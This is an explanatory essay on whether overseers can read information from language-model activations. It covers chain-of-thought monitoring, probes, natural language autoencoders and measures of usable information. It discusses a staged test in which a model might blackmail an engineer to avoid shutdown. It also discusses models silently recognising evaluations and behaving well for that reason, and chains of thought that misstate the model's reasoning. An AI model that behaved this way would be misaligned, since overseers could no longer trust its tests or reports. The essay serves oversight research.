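# How accessible is the information inside neural networks to human overseers?

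## What does it mean for an overseer to read a model's internals?

A neural network, such as the large language model behind a chatbot or coding agent, is a computer program that works by arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Developers set up a training process that gradually adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good, rather than writing the program's rules themselves. According to Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

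A neural network computes a great deal that doesn't appear in its output. For instance, a model writing a reply may represent its user's likely occupation without mentioning it. An overseer is a person who must judge what a model knows, intends or has done, possibly with help from software or other AI systems. Overseers would often like to have this unstated information too. A developer can save every number the model computes as it runs, but turning those numbers into something a person can use is hard. It is an open question whether people can do that with about as much effort as it takes to read what the model writes.

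### From text to numbers and back

There are two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever text the model receives. The network computes activations afresh from each input, and "an activation" means the list of numbers at one layer and one position in the text. General knowledge, such as which city is the capital of Texas, has to be stored in the weights. The activations contain what the model has computed about the current conversation, so an overseer who wants to know how the model represents its present situation would look there.

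A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all frontier systems use a design called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how transformers work in terms that much later work on internals has adopted. The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The list then passes through the model's layers. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 of them. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and each position in the text has its own.

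A layer does its work in two steps. Attention copies information from the streams of earlier positions into the stream of the current one, and a feed-forward network then transforms what it finds at each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for a single position, which in simplified notation is:

h(k) = h(k−1) + A(k) + F(k)

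Here h(k) is the residual stream after layer k, A(k) is what attention adds at that layer and F(k) is what the feed-forward network adds. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by another table of weights to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities. The program draws the next token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the following token.

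Nothing in this design makes the stream easy for a person to read. The individual places on the list have no special standing, because one could rotate the whole stream, as one rotates the axes of a graph, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The design therefore gives no reason to expect the 400th number, say, to stand for suspicion. The stream also has far fewer places than there are neurons, or computing units, before and after it. In a typical model, each feed-forward network has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has places, and so do the later layers. Elhage and colleagues expected activations at such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret. There are also too many numbers for a person to read through. In round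 figures, a model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per stream produces a billion numbers for 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of text.

A reader, here, is any procedure that takes a model's internals and returns an answer or a description. It may be a short formula that outputs yes or no, or a second language model that writes a paragraph. Its builder has to choose which layers and positions it reads. Information that one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer removes it, and attention may have moved it away from the words it concerns. Researchers call methods that use a model's internals white-box, and methods that use only its inputs and outputs black-box.

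### What overseers read without opening the model

Most oversight is black-box, meaning that it does not depend on understanding a model's inner workings. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that developers still generally evaluated and monitored their systems this way. The simplest thing for an overseer to read is the model's answer, which for an agent includes the commands it runs and the files it changes.

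Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring it. An automated system reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious, and the developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case for closer review. The paper gives two reasons why the text may be informative. First, a transformer needs it for hard tasks. While the model computes a single token, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones, and it can return to the early layers only through a token the model has already written. A long enough series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the text at some point. Second, models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks even when they don't need to, though this is only a tendency, which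 a change in training might remove.

Finally, an overseer can ask the model to explain itself after the fact, for example by asking why it deleted a file.

All of this text can leave out part of the model's reasoning, because a model can reason in its activations without writing the steps down. The text can also misstate the reasoning, because the model generates its explanations too, and nothing guarantees that they match the computation they describe. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a Claude model that explained that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, when it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

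### A model that may take its situation for a test

Before releasing a model, developers place it in staged situations to see whether it will do something harmful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such test, in which the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The developer wants to know whether the model will use the affair to blackmail Kyle.

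Suppose the model leaves Kyle alone, and neither its answer nor its chain of thought mentions a test. The developer still can't conclude that the model does not blackmail people, because it may have recognised the scene as staged and behaved well for that reason. If so, the result is weak evidence of how it would act with a real engineer and a real affair. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this silent recognition unverbalized evaluation awareness. The worry is reasonable because recent Claude models sometimes write that they suspect they are in a safety test, but how often they suspect it without saying so has to be measured.

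Saying that the model "believes" it is in a test means here that its activations carry the information "this is a test" in a form that can affect what the rest of the network does. This definition leaves open whether a language model has beliefs in the sense that a person does.

### Present, extractable, affordable

An overseer who wants to know how the model interpreted the Kyle scenario faces three separate questions that are easy to confuse.

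The most basic condition is that the information is present in the activations. If the activations would be exactly the same whether or not the model took the scene for a test, an overseer could not use them to tell which was the case. This condition is weak, though, because the residual streams hold the tokens of the whole transcript at the very start of the computation. Anything a clever person could work out from the transcript is therefore present before the model has worked out anything. The overseer wants to know what the model has concluded, and showing that someone could draw a conclusion from the same text does not establish that the model has drawn it.

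The overseer also needs a procedure that extracts the information by taking the activations and returning the right answer. Saving every activation to disk preserves whatever information is present but doesn't extract it. Two records can hold the same information and still differ greatly in which parts of it are easy to find. A procedure may also exist in principle without anyone having found it, or may need more computation than anyone has.

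The procedure must also be practical for the overseer. A safety team with thousands of transcripts and three weeks until release needs a method for reading the model's internals that it can build, run and trust within that time. Even a sound demonstration that the model "knows" it is in a test may not give the team such a method.

### What a reading costs

How practical a reader is depends on how much effort it takes to build it, to use it each time, and to check whether its answer is right.

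A natural language autoencoder, a tool that Anthropic published in May 2026, is a pair of models. One turns an activation from a language model into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that building the tool requires reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on two copies of a language model. Using it requires generating hundreds of tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to read every position in a long transcript. Anyone can check a description's claims about the text in front of the model by comparing them with that text, but there is no original against which to check claims about the model's reasoning.

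That last difficulty is general. As Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?*, the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them. They instead test the explanation's predictions. For example, if the proposed cause of a model's coding mistake is misleading names in the program, one can change the names and see whether the mistake goes away. In their procedure, an AI agent tries 5 to 15 such edits for each puzzling behaviour, and they sample 30 responses to evaluate each edit. A complete investigation costs roughly one to two dollars in model usage fees, which is cheap for a single question but adds up over thousands of transcripts.

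It also works only where a suitable edit exists. In the Kyle scenario, an edit that made the scene more lifelike might well lower the model's suspicion, but it would alter other things too, and any of them could cause a change in behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues give whether unstated awareness of a test drove a behaviour as an example of a question with no clean experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who accept that the model's true belief is unobservable, check their reader indirectly by building inputs that a model should be more or less likely to take for tests and seeing whether the readings rise and fall accordingly. Such a check can give some confidence in the reader as a whole, but it cannot confirm its reading of any one transcript.

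Reading outputs also involves setup, reading and checking, but in different proportions from reading internals. The overseer needs almost no setup, because the model already writes in a human language. Each page then takes time to read, or money to have an automated monitor read it. Checking can take as much work as it does for internals. If the chain of thought doesn't mention a test, the overseer still has to find out whether the omission means anything, and a fair comparison should count that effort too.

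How much the fixed cost matters depends on how often the overseer will use the reader. If F is the fixed cost, N the number of readings, m the marginal cost and c the cost of checking one answer, the cost of each checked answer is:

F/N + m + c

A company that runs a reader over millions of conversations can ignore even a large one-time effort F, but an outside auditor with one question about one model must put in nearly all of F for a single answer. Checking can move from the per-answer effort c into F if someone tests the reader thoroughly on cases where the truth is known and then trusts its later answers. That trust is justified only to the extent that the new cases resemble the tested ones.

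Reading a network's internals takes both computation and the time of people who know how to interpret them. A developer can buy more computation, but those people's time is scarce. In March 2025 Anthropic estimated that its researchers needed a few hours to understand what its tracing method revealed about a single prompt, even one of only tens of words. A method like that could be impractical for routine oversight even if it ran on very cheap hardware. Other AI systems can do some of the interpreting, which replaces human hours with computation, but then somebody has to check their interpretations.

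Reading internals takes effort comparable to reading outputs if an overseer can answer the same question, with about the same confidence, without vastly more human time or computation in total for building, using and checking the reader. "Comparable" is meant loosely, since a factor of two or three would hardly matter to the team testing the model with Kyle, though a factor of a thousand would. For some questions, the outputs may offer no trustworthy answer however hard the overseer tries. The sensible yardstick is then the effort an overseer ordinarily puts into reading a transcript and questioning the model about it.

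## How can two representations hold the same information and differ in what they make easy?

A person can find a name in an alphabetical telephone directory of 1,000,000 names by opening it in the middle, seeing which half the name must be in, and repeating this with that half. Each comparison halves what is left, and 2^20 is just over a million, so about 20 comparisons are enough. If the same entries were in random order, the person would have to check them one by one, which would take about 500,000 comparisons on average. At one comparison a second, the search would take about 20 seconds in the alphabetical directory and nearly six days without a break in the random one.

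Now suppose the person has a number and wants to know whose it is. Alphabetical order doesn't help, so the search takes about 500,000 comparisons in either directory. A directory sorted by number would make this search quick but the search for a name slow.

Someone could also put the random directory into alphabetical order. That takes roughly 20 million comparisons, about as many as 40 searches through the unsorted version take. Like building a tool to read a network's internals, the sorting has to be done only once, and it saves work overall only if people look up enough names afterwards.

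### Two kinds of equivalence

*Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (Waszek, 2024) traces the terms for this distinction to a 1970s dispute in psychology over whether people think in pictures. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both showed the same solid object at different angles. The time people took to say yes grew in proportion to the difference in angle, as if they were rotating a picture in their heads at a steady speed. Other psychologists doubted that such pictures existed and thought the mind stored something closer to descriptions.

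In *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, tried to make the dispute testable. He treated stored thoughts like data in a computer, where the form of the data shows in which operations are fast. He called two representations informationally equivalent if one can construct each from the other without losing information, and computationally equivalent if one can also extract the same information from each with about the same amount of computation.

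Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, adapted the definitions to problems on paper. Two representations are informationally equivalent if all the information in each can be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, anything that can be inferred easily and quickly from the information explicit in either can also be inferred easily and quickly from the information explicit in the other.

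The two directories are informationally equivalent as long as the random order carried no information. If the entries had been in the order people got their telephones, sorting them would have destroyed that information. The directories are not computationally equivalent, because finding a name is quick only in the sorted one.

Simon's example is a rectangle twice as wide as it is high. One line cuts it into two squares, another runs from corner to corner, and the problem is to determine whether the lines cross inside the rectangle. Someone with only this verbal description and the axioms of geometry has to prove a theorem. Someone with coordinates can write the lines as x = 1 and y = 1 − x/2 and solve for the crossing point, (1, ½). Someone with a drawing can see that the lines cross. Simon counts all three representations as informationally equivalent, though most people find the proof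 hardest and the drawing easiest.

Two representations can also fail to be informationally equivalent because only one can be recovered from the other. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube whose front face seems to jump to the back as one looks at it. A viewer has a particular cube in mind, with one face in front. One can recover the drawing from that cube, but can't tell from the drawing which of the two possible cubes the viewer sees.

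Simon allowed a looser version of computational equivalence, in which one representation may be slower than the other by the same factor for every operation. He wanted to compare people with computer simulations, and a constant difference in speed didn't matter for that purpose. It does matter to an overseer, who could need a thousand times longer to answer each question from a network's internals than from its outputs, even if the two were equivalent in this looser sense.

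### A pulley problem in sentences and in a diagram

Larkin and Simon divide the work of using a representation into search, recognition and inference. Search means finding the items that a rule needs, and recognition means noticing that those items meet the rule's conditions. Inference means applying the rule to add a new fact.

Larkin and Simon's first example has two weights, three pulleys and some weightless ropes. The first weight hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the other end of this rope helps to hold up the second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, down under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and the second weight also hangs from pulley C. The problem is to work out how heavy the second weight is compared with the first if nothing moves. Everyone they gave it to drew a sketch.

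The physics is easy. If the first weight is 1, the tension in its rope is 1 on both sides of pulley A, so the pulley pulls on the next rope with a force of 2. That rope has a tension of 2 all along its length and lifts pulley C on both sides, with a total force of 4. The second weight hangs from the first rope and from pulley C, so it weighs 1 + 4 = 5. Larkin and Simon's rules give this answer in seven inferences.

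To measure the effort of working from sentences, they wrote the problem as a list of 25 short statements, such as "the first weight hangs from rope p". They then counted how many statements a simple program must check before it can apply each rule. The first inference takes 25 checks because its rule applies only if no other rope supports the first weight, so the program must check the whole list. All seven inferences together take 138 checks.

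The diagram version stores the same statements by location. When the program reaches a rope, it immediately finds what the rope is attached to and moves from there to a neighbouring location. It never has more than two neighbours to choose from, and a wrong choice fails immediately. The inferences and the answer are the same as before, but almost all of the searching is gone. The figure of 138 depends on a rather inefficient way of going through the list, and a program with an index of ropes would do better, though someone would have to make the index.

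Their second example, from geometry, shows how much work recognition takes. Two lines cross a pair of parallel lines, and the task is to prove that the triangles they form are congruent. The theorems needed are about angles and sides of triangles, which the problem's wording mostly doesn't mention. Larkin and Simon's program started with 15 items and needed 41 steps to add the 78 points, segments, angles and triangles that a person sees in the figure. It then took five steps to do the geometry.

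Sentences and diagrams differed least in inference, because the same rules work on both. Better rules save effort whatever the representation. For example, someone who knows that a rope has the same tension on both sides of a pulley doesn't have to work it out from Newton's laws every time.

An overseer with a model's saved activations must do all three jobs. The search covers every layer and position, but recognition is probably harder, because a person who found the right numbers couldn't tell by looking at them that they had anything to do with a test. Once someone has established that the model took the Kyle scenario for a test, they need no special skill to infer that its good behaviour is weak evidence.

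### Ease depends on the reader as well as the question

A computer that makes 100 million comparisons a second can search half of the unsorted directory in five thousandths of a second. The difference between the two versions therefore hardly matters to someone searching on such a computer, but it matters a great deal to someone with a printed copy.

How easy a representation is to use also depends on what the reader has learned. Larkin and Simon point out that someone fluent in Russian written in Cyrillic letters and English written in Roman letters will struggle to read Russian in Roman letters, though the words are the same. Similarly, a strong chess player sees an open file, a column of empty squares running up the board, where a beginner sees separate empty squares. Training can close such gaps, but the learner has to acquire a whole new set of rules for recognising things.

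Waszek's criticism starts from this dependence. Simon had hoped to explain the whole difference between a picture and a sentence by which operations each makes fast. Waszek argues that Simon's account ends up describing a representation only by its list of fast operations, and that this list depends on how the representation is used as well as on the representation itself. The program for the pulley diagram, for example, only moves from an object to whatever it is attached to. A table of connections would serve as well, so on Simon's account the table and the diagram are the same representation. A person might also use the diagram to spot a symmetry or find the lowest weight, but the program does neither. In the geometry problem, an expert sees at a glance which pairs of angles must be equal and a novice has to work it out, so one drawing counts as two representations. Larkin and Simon also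 assume that people can see the angles and triangles with almost no effort, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

Simon and Larkin had already conceded much of this. They define a representation as data together with the programs that work on it, and they conclude that diagrams help only people who know how to use them. The criticism therefore counts against the attempt to define a picture, but the two definitions still work for comparing one pairing of record and user with another. Some of these comparisons also hold for a wide range of users. Waszek imagines a university that shelves its student files by number. Fetching a file by number takes about as long with thousands of students as with three, while the time to find one by name grows in proportion to the number of students. This remains true if much faster robots replace the archivists.

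For oversight, accessibility should depend on the user anyway. We can meaningfully ask whether a particular safety team, with its tools, can find out from a model's activations if the model suspected a test, but it is unclear what it would mean for activations to be legible "in themselves". Waszek's archivists could also leave the files where they are and write an index of names, and the office upstairs would never notice the difference. A reader for activations works like that index. It makes some questions quick to answer without changing the network, though making it takes work.

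### Weights and input against activations

Anyone who has a model's weights and its input can run the model and compute all the activations, up to small rounding differences. But nobody could reconstruct the weights from the activations of, for example, a conversation about cooking, which leaves most of what the model has stored about Texas unused. An overseer with the activations can therefore have the same information as one with the weights and input only if both have the weights. Whether they do then depends on whether the activations determine the input.

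If the overseer has saved every layer, they obviously do, since the stream begins with the embedding of each token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove something much less obvious: the final activation at the last position is enough by itself. For any two different prompts s and s′, they consider the squared distance between the final activations r that a model with weights θ computes from them:

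h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The parts of a standard transformer are real-analytic functions, a type of smooth function, and so is h. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of falling into. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights for which h is not zero, which rules out the first case. They then show that training by gradient descent doesn't move the weights into that set. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same final activation.

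The theorem assumes numbers of unlimited precision, which computers don't have. An activation of 10,000 numbers at 16 bits each has 160,000 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits to specify. So there are more possible prompts of 10,000 tokens than possible activations, and some of these prompts must share an activation. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so for practical purposes the answer to the first question is yes, and the input and the activations hold the same information given the weights.

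However, the theorem also holds before training, when the weights are random and the network has learned nothing, so it tells us very little about what a model has inferred.

The effort needed to recover a prompt can also vary greatly when the information is the same. With an activation for every position, one can recover the tokens in order, because each activation depends only on the tokens up to that point. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so recovering a ten-token prompt this way takes at most 500,000 trials, while trying whole prompts would take up to 10^47. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested the position-by-position algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues on GPT-2. The algorithm recovered all 100 ten-token prompts exactly, in 0.65 seconds per token, while the paper's own method took 18 to 31 seconds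 per token. Both need the model's weights. Recovery from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient way to do it.

An overseer working with pencil and paper could use neither the activations nor the weights and input. A model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations per token, which would take a person more than 6,000 years at one per second. An overseer with a computer can get the activations from the weights and input by running the model once, so the two representations are nearly computationally equivalent, but the overseer still can't read either of them.

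The activations have an advantage over the raw tokens for a reader who can only use a simple formula. By the middle layers the network has already done much of the interpretation of the text, just as drawing the figure completes much of the geometry problem. A short formula may then get an answer from the activations that it could never get from the tokens. V-information measures how much information a reader limited in this way can use.

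People sometimes say that whatever a model knows is "all in the weights". The weights and the input together do contain all the information needed to work out everything the model computes, but knowing this isn't enough to find a particular piece of information or to predict how long finding it will take. Similarly, a phone directory sorted by name contains the owner of every number listed in it, but someone who has only the number may have to read the entries one by one to find the owner.

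### Activations against the chain of thought

An overseer who has the weights can feed the prompt and the chain of thought back into the model and get the same activations again, so for that overseer the text and the activations hold the same information, as in the previous comparison. But people usually read a chain of thought without running the model, and for them the two are not informationally equivalent. The text can be recovered from the activations, because the model takes in each token it has written, but the activations can't be recovered from the text alone. Two models could write the same paragraph about Kyle even if only one of them represented the scene as a test.

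Much of the loss happens when the program draws a token from the model's list of probabilities. *Language Models are Injective* covers only activations, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small change to the proof would show that the complete list of probabilities also almost surely identifies the prompt. The chain of thought keeps only one token from each list, which carries at most 17 bits, so the reader can't see how probable the other tokens were.

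Representations that are not informationally equivalent can't be computationally equivalent, by definition, but we can still compare how easily each one yields the information they share. If a model writes that it should check the date on an invoice, a person understands that within a second or two, thanks to a lifetime's practice with language. Getting the same step from the activations requires a tool that someone has built and tested. If the model has a suspicion that it never writes down, rereading the text won't reveal it unless it left some indirect trace there, so the activations may be the only place to look, however difficult the search. The text can also mislead, as the Claude model's account of how it did addition did.

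### An activation against a description of it

A tool such as the natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a passage of text. A text can be informationally equivalent to an activation even though two hundred tokens hold at most about 3,400 bits and the activation has room for 160,000, because the weights and the prompt completely determine the activation. For anyone who has the weights, the prompt itself is equivalent to the final activation, except in the rare cases where different prompts produce the same one. But the prompt is useless as a description of the activation, because the overseer already has it and it doesn't show what the model made of it.

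A description that helps an overseer can't be informationally equivalent to the activation it describes. It might say that the model seems to regard the scene as staged and leave out nearly everything else, so the activation's exact numbers can't be rebuilt from it. Equivalence may also fail in the other direction, because the description can go beyond the numbers, much as a person looking at the Necker cube sees one face as the front when the drawing allows two. If the activation fits both "this is a test" and "this is a story about a test", a description that mentions only the first makes a claim that can't be inferred from the activation.

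Where a description is correct, a person can use it far more quickly than the activation, which they can't read at all without a tool. The description doesn't help with anything it omits. Someone with only a number can still find its owner in the alphabetical directory by checking every entry, but an overseer can't learn about tests from a description that never mentions them, however long they study it. They have to go back to the activation with a different reader.

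## How is information measured when the reader's computation is limited?

Claude Shannon published the standard measure of information in 1948. It does not account for the work needed to use the information, which leads to an odd result when researchers apply it to the inside of a neural network.

Suppose half of a safety team's transcripts come from staged tests and half from real use, and let Y stand for which kind a transcript is. Before looking at a transcript, the team has one bit of uncertainty about Y. In general, the uncertainty H(Y), or entropy, is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the answer that turns out to be right. If X is something the team can look at, H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains on average once they have seen it. The mutual information between X and Y is the reduction:

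I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

In this example it is 1 bit if X always settles the question and 0 if X has nothing to do with it.

According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, no computation on X can raise this figure. For any function t:

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

A reader with unlimited computation can work out any function t(X) from X, so X must be at least as useful to them as t(X). A network computes its layers one after another from the input tokens, so by Shannon's measure no layer can hold more information about a property Y than the tokens do. By the same measure, an overseer who has the transcript can learn nothing more about Y from the activations.

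### What a perfect probe would measure

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. Much early work on probes was about grammar, because linguists had already labelled large collections of sentences. A typical probe classified "love" as a noun or a verb in a sentence such as "love is blind". If the probe was accurate on new sentences, researchers tended to conclude that the network had learned about parts of speech.

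Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) questioned this conclusion in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treated probing as estimating the mutual information between activations and a property. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and researchers can know this without training a probe. A later proof by Nikolaou and colleagues supports the premise that different sentences produce different activations.

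Taking the same view, Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should use the best probe they can train. A probe gives each possible answer a probability, and its log loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. The average log loss can't be lower than H(Y|X), so every probe gives a lower limit on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a closer one. Researchers had usually kept their probes simple, hoping that they would pick up structure in the activations but be unable to learn the task by themselves. Pimentel and colleagues replied that picking up structure and learning the task are the same thing in terms of mutual information.

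Pimentel and colleagues then trained large probes to label parts of speech in eleven languages. They compared activations from BERT, a language model from 2018, with fastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. BERT's activations determine which word they belong to, so in theory they hold at least as much information as fastText's numbers. But the probes did better with BERT in only five of the languages. In Turkish they did worse, with an average loss of 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. The information must have been there, but the probes couldn't learn to extract it from a limited number of examples. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, and that they needed a better definition of "easy".

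### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers one possible definition. Its opening example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader whose computation is limited.

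Xu and colleagues start by fixing a family V of functions that the reader may use, for example all linear classifiers. Each function takes X and gives a probability to every possible value of Y. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that any function in the family can achieve, or approach as closely as one likes:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

H_V(Y) is the lowest expected loss without any input. The V-information from X to Y is the difference:

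I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The family V must include predictions that ignore X, so that access to X can never make the best prediction worse and V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions of a numerical quantity, with errors of a fixed spread, V-information reduces to the fraction of the quantity's variance explained, multiplied by that variance.

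An example with two coin tosses shows the difference from Shannon's measure. Let a and b be independent tosses, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Someone who sees both tosses knows Y, so the mutual information between the tosses and Y is 1 bit.

A linear reader computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and turns it into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that Y is 1. There are four equally likely cases:

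| a | b | Y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | c + w₁ + w₂ |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | c − w₁ − w₂ |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | c + w₁ − w₂ |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | c − w₁ + w₂ |

The reader needs low scores in the top two rows and high scores in the bottom two. But the scores in each pair average c, so any weights that improve the score in one row worsen it by the same amount in the other row with the same Y. A wrong score raises log loss more than an equally large right score lowers it, so the best choice is to set w₁, w₂ and c to zero and always answer 50%. The loss is then 1 bit per example, so H_V(Y|X) = 1 and the V-information is 1 − 1 = 0.

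Now suppose the linear reader also receives the product ab, which is +1 if the tosses are the same and −1 if they differ. It can use the score s = −k·ab, and its loss approaches zero as k grows, so the V-information about Y rises from 0 to 1 bit. The mutual information stays the same because a and b already determine ab. Multiplying a and b has therefore created usable information, even though, by the data processing inequality, no processing of a and b can increase their mutual information with Y.

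A neural network can do this multiplication with one hidden layer of two neurons, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. If one neuron receives a + b and the other −a − b, their outputs add up to 2 when the tosses are the same and 0 when they differ, and subtracting 1 gives ab. A reader with its own hidden layer could therefore get the whole bit from the raw tosses. The figure of zero depends on V as well as on the tosses, much as Waszek found that a diagram's usefulness depends on who is using it.

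A team can use V-information to ask what the activations add for a reader that already has the text. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, use a conditional version for questions of this kind:

I_V(X→Y | Φ) = H_V(Y|Φ) − H_V(Y|Φ, X)

If Φ is the transcript and X is an activation, Shannon's version of this quantity is always zero, but the V version can be well above zero. In the same way, the product gave a full bit of information to a linear reader that already had both tosses.

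In practice, researchers train one model with the input and another without it, then compare their losses on new examples. Zhang and colleagues applied this method to a collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The full text gave their model family 0.969 bits of usable information. When they kept only the words that both sentences shared, 0.289 bits remained, though shared words alone should reveal little about how the sentences are related. A safety team could similarly check how much of a reader's success at detecting tests comes from a few telltale words.

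The measure can also be applied to single examples. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 without the input and 0.9 with it, the input contributed log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If the probability fell to 0.1, the input contributed about −2.3 bits. A team needs to know the right answer to calculate this, so they can't use it to decide how far to trust a reading of a new transcript.

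For simple families of functions, Xu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the estimation error that shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples. For large neural networks, nobody can be sure that training has found the best function in the family, so a low estimate may only mean that training went badly.

### Putting a price on the probe

A linear probe and a large network used as a probe may both be 97% accurate, but the large network may have computed much more of the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The network being studied can't have learned these made-up labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word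 and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, another language model from 2018. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons was barely more accurate on the real labels (97.3%) but far better at memorising the random ones (92.8%), so its selectivity was 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6, with hardly any loss of accuracy on the real labels.

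Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language partly means memorising its words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity gave a misleading ranking. The paper's method, which queries a language model through a prompt, was 74.48% accurate on random labels. That made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, though the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as a check on high probe accuracy.

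Many recent probes can hardly memorise anything. To build one, researchers subtract the average activation over one set of examples from the average over a contrasting set, then apply the resulting direction to new data without further training. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares the scores of such probes with those from random labels and from random directions. The two controls differ mainly in how widely their scores vary, which affects how high a real score must be to stand out from chance.

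*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines accuracy and effort in one number. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they both had a good probe, she could send very little, because the probe would already predict nearly all the labels. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the bits needed to get it to him count too.

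In one of the two methods, the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights and then whatever Bob still needs to recover the labels. A complicated probe takes more bits to send because it needs more weights at higher precision. In the other, the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and both of them train the same probe on those labels, so she never has to send the weights. She uses the probe to compress the next batch, and they retrain on everything sent so far. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels. If a probe can learn the property from a few examples, the later batches take very few bits.

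The results below are for ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. Lengths are for the variational code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

Sending the roughly 950,000 labels without a probe would take about 5.2 million bits. On layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random labels differ by less than six points, but the random labels take more than five times as many bits. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels, but the description length still shows that the real labels are easier to predict. The online code gave similar results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists both codes as standard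 methods.

The choice of measure can change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was more selective on layer 2 than on layer 1 (31.4 versus 26.0), while Voita and Titov's description length is shorter, and so better, on layer 1. Selectivity falls when it is easy to tell which word an activation belongs to, but that doesn't hurt someone who only wants the part of speech. Description length is therefore probably the better guide for an overseer who wants an answer with little computation.

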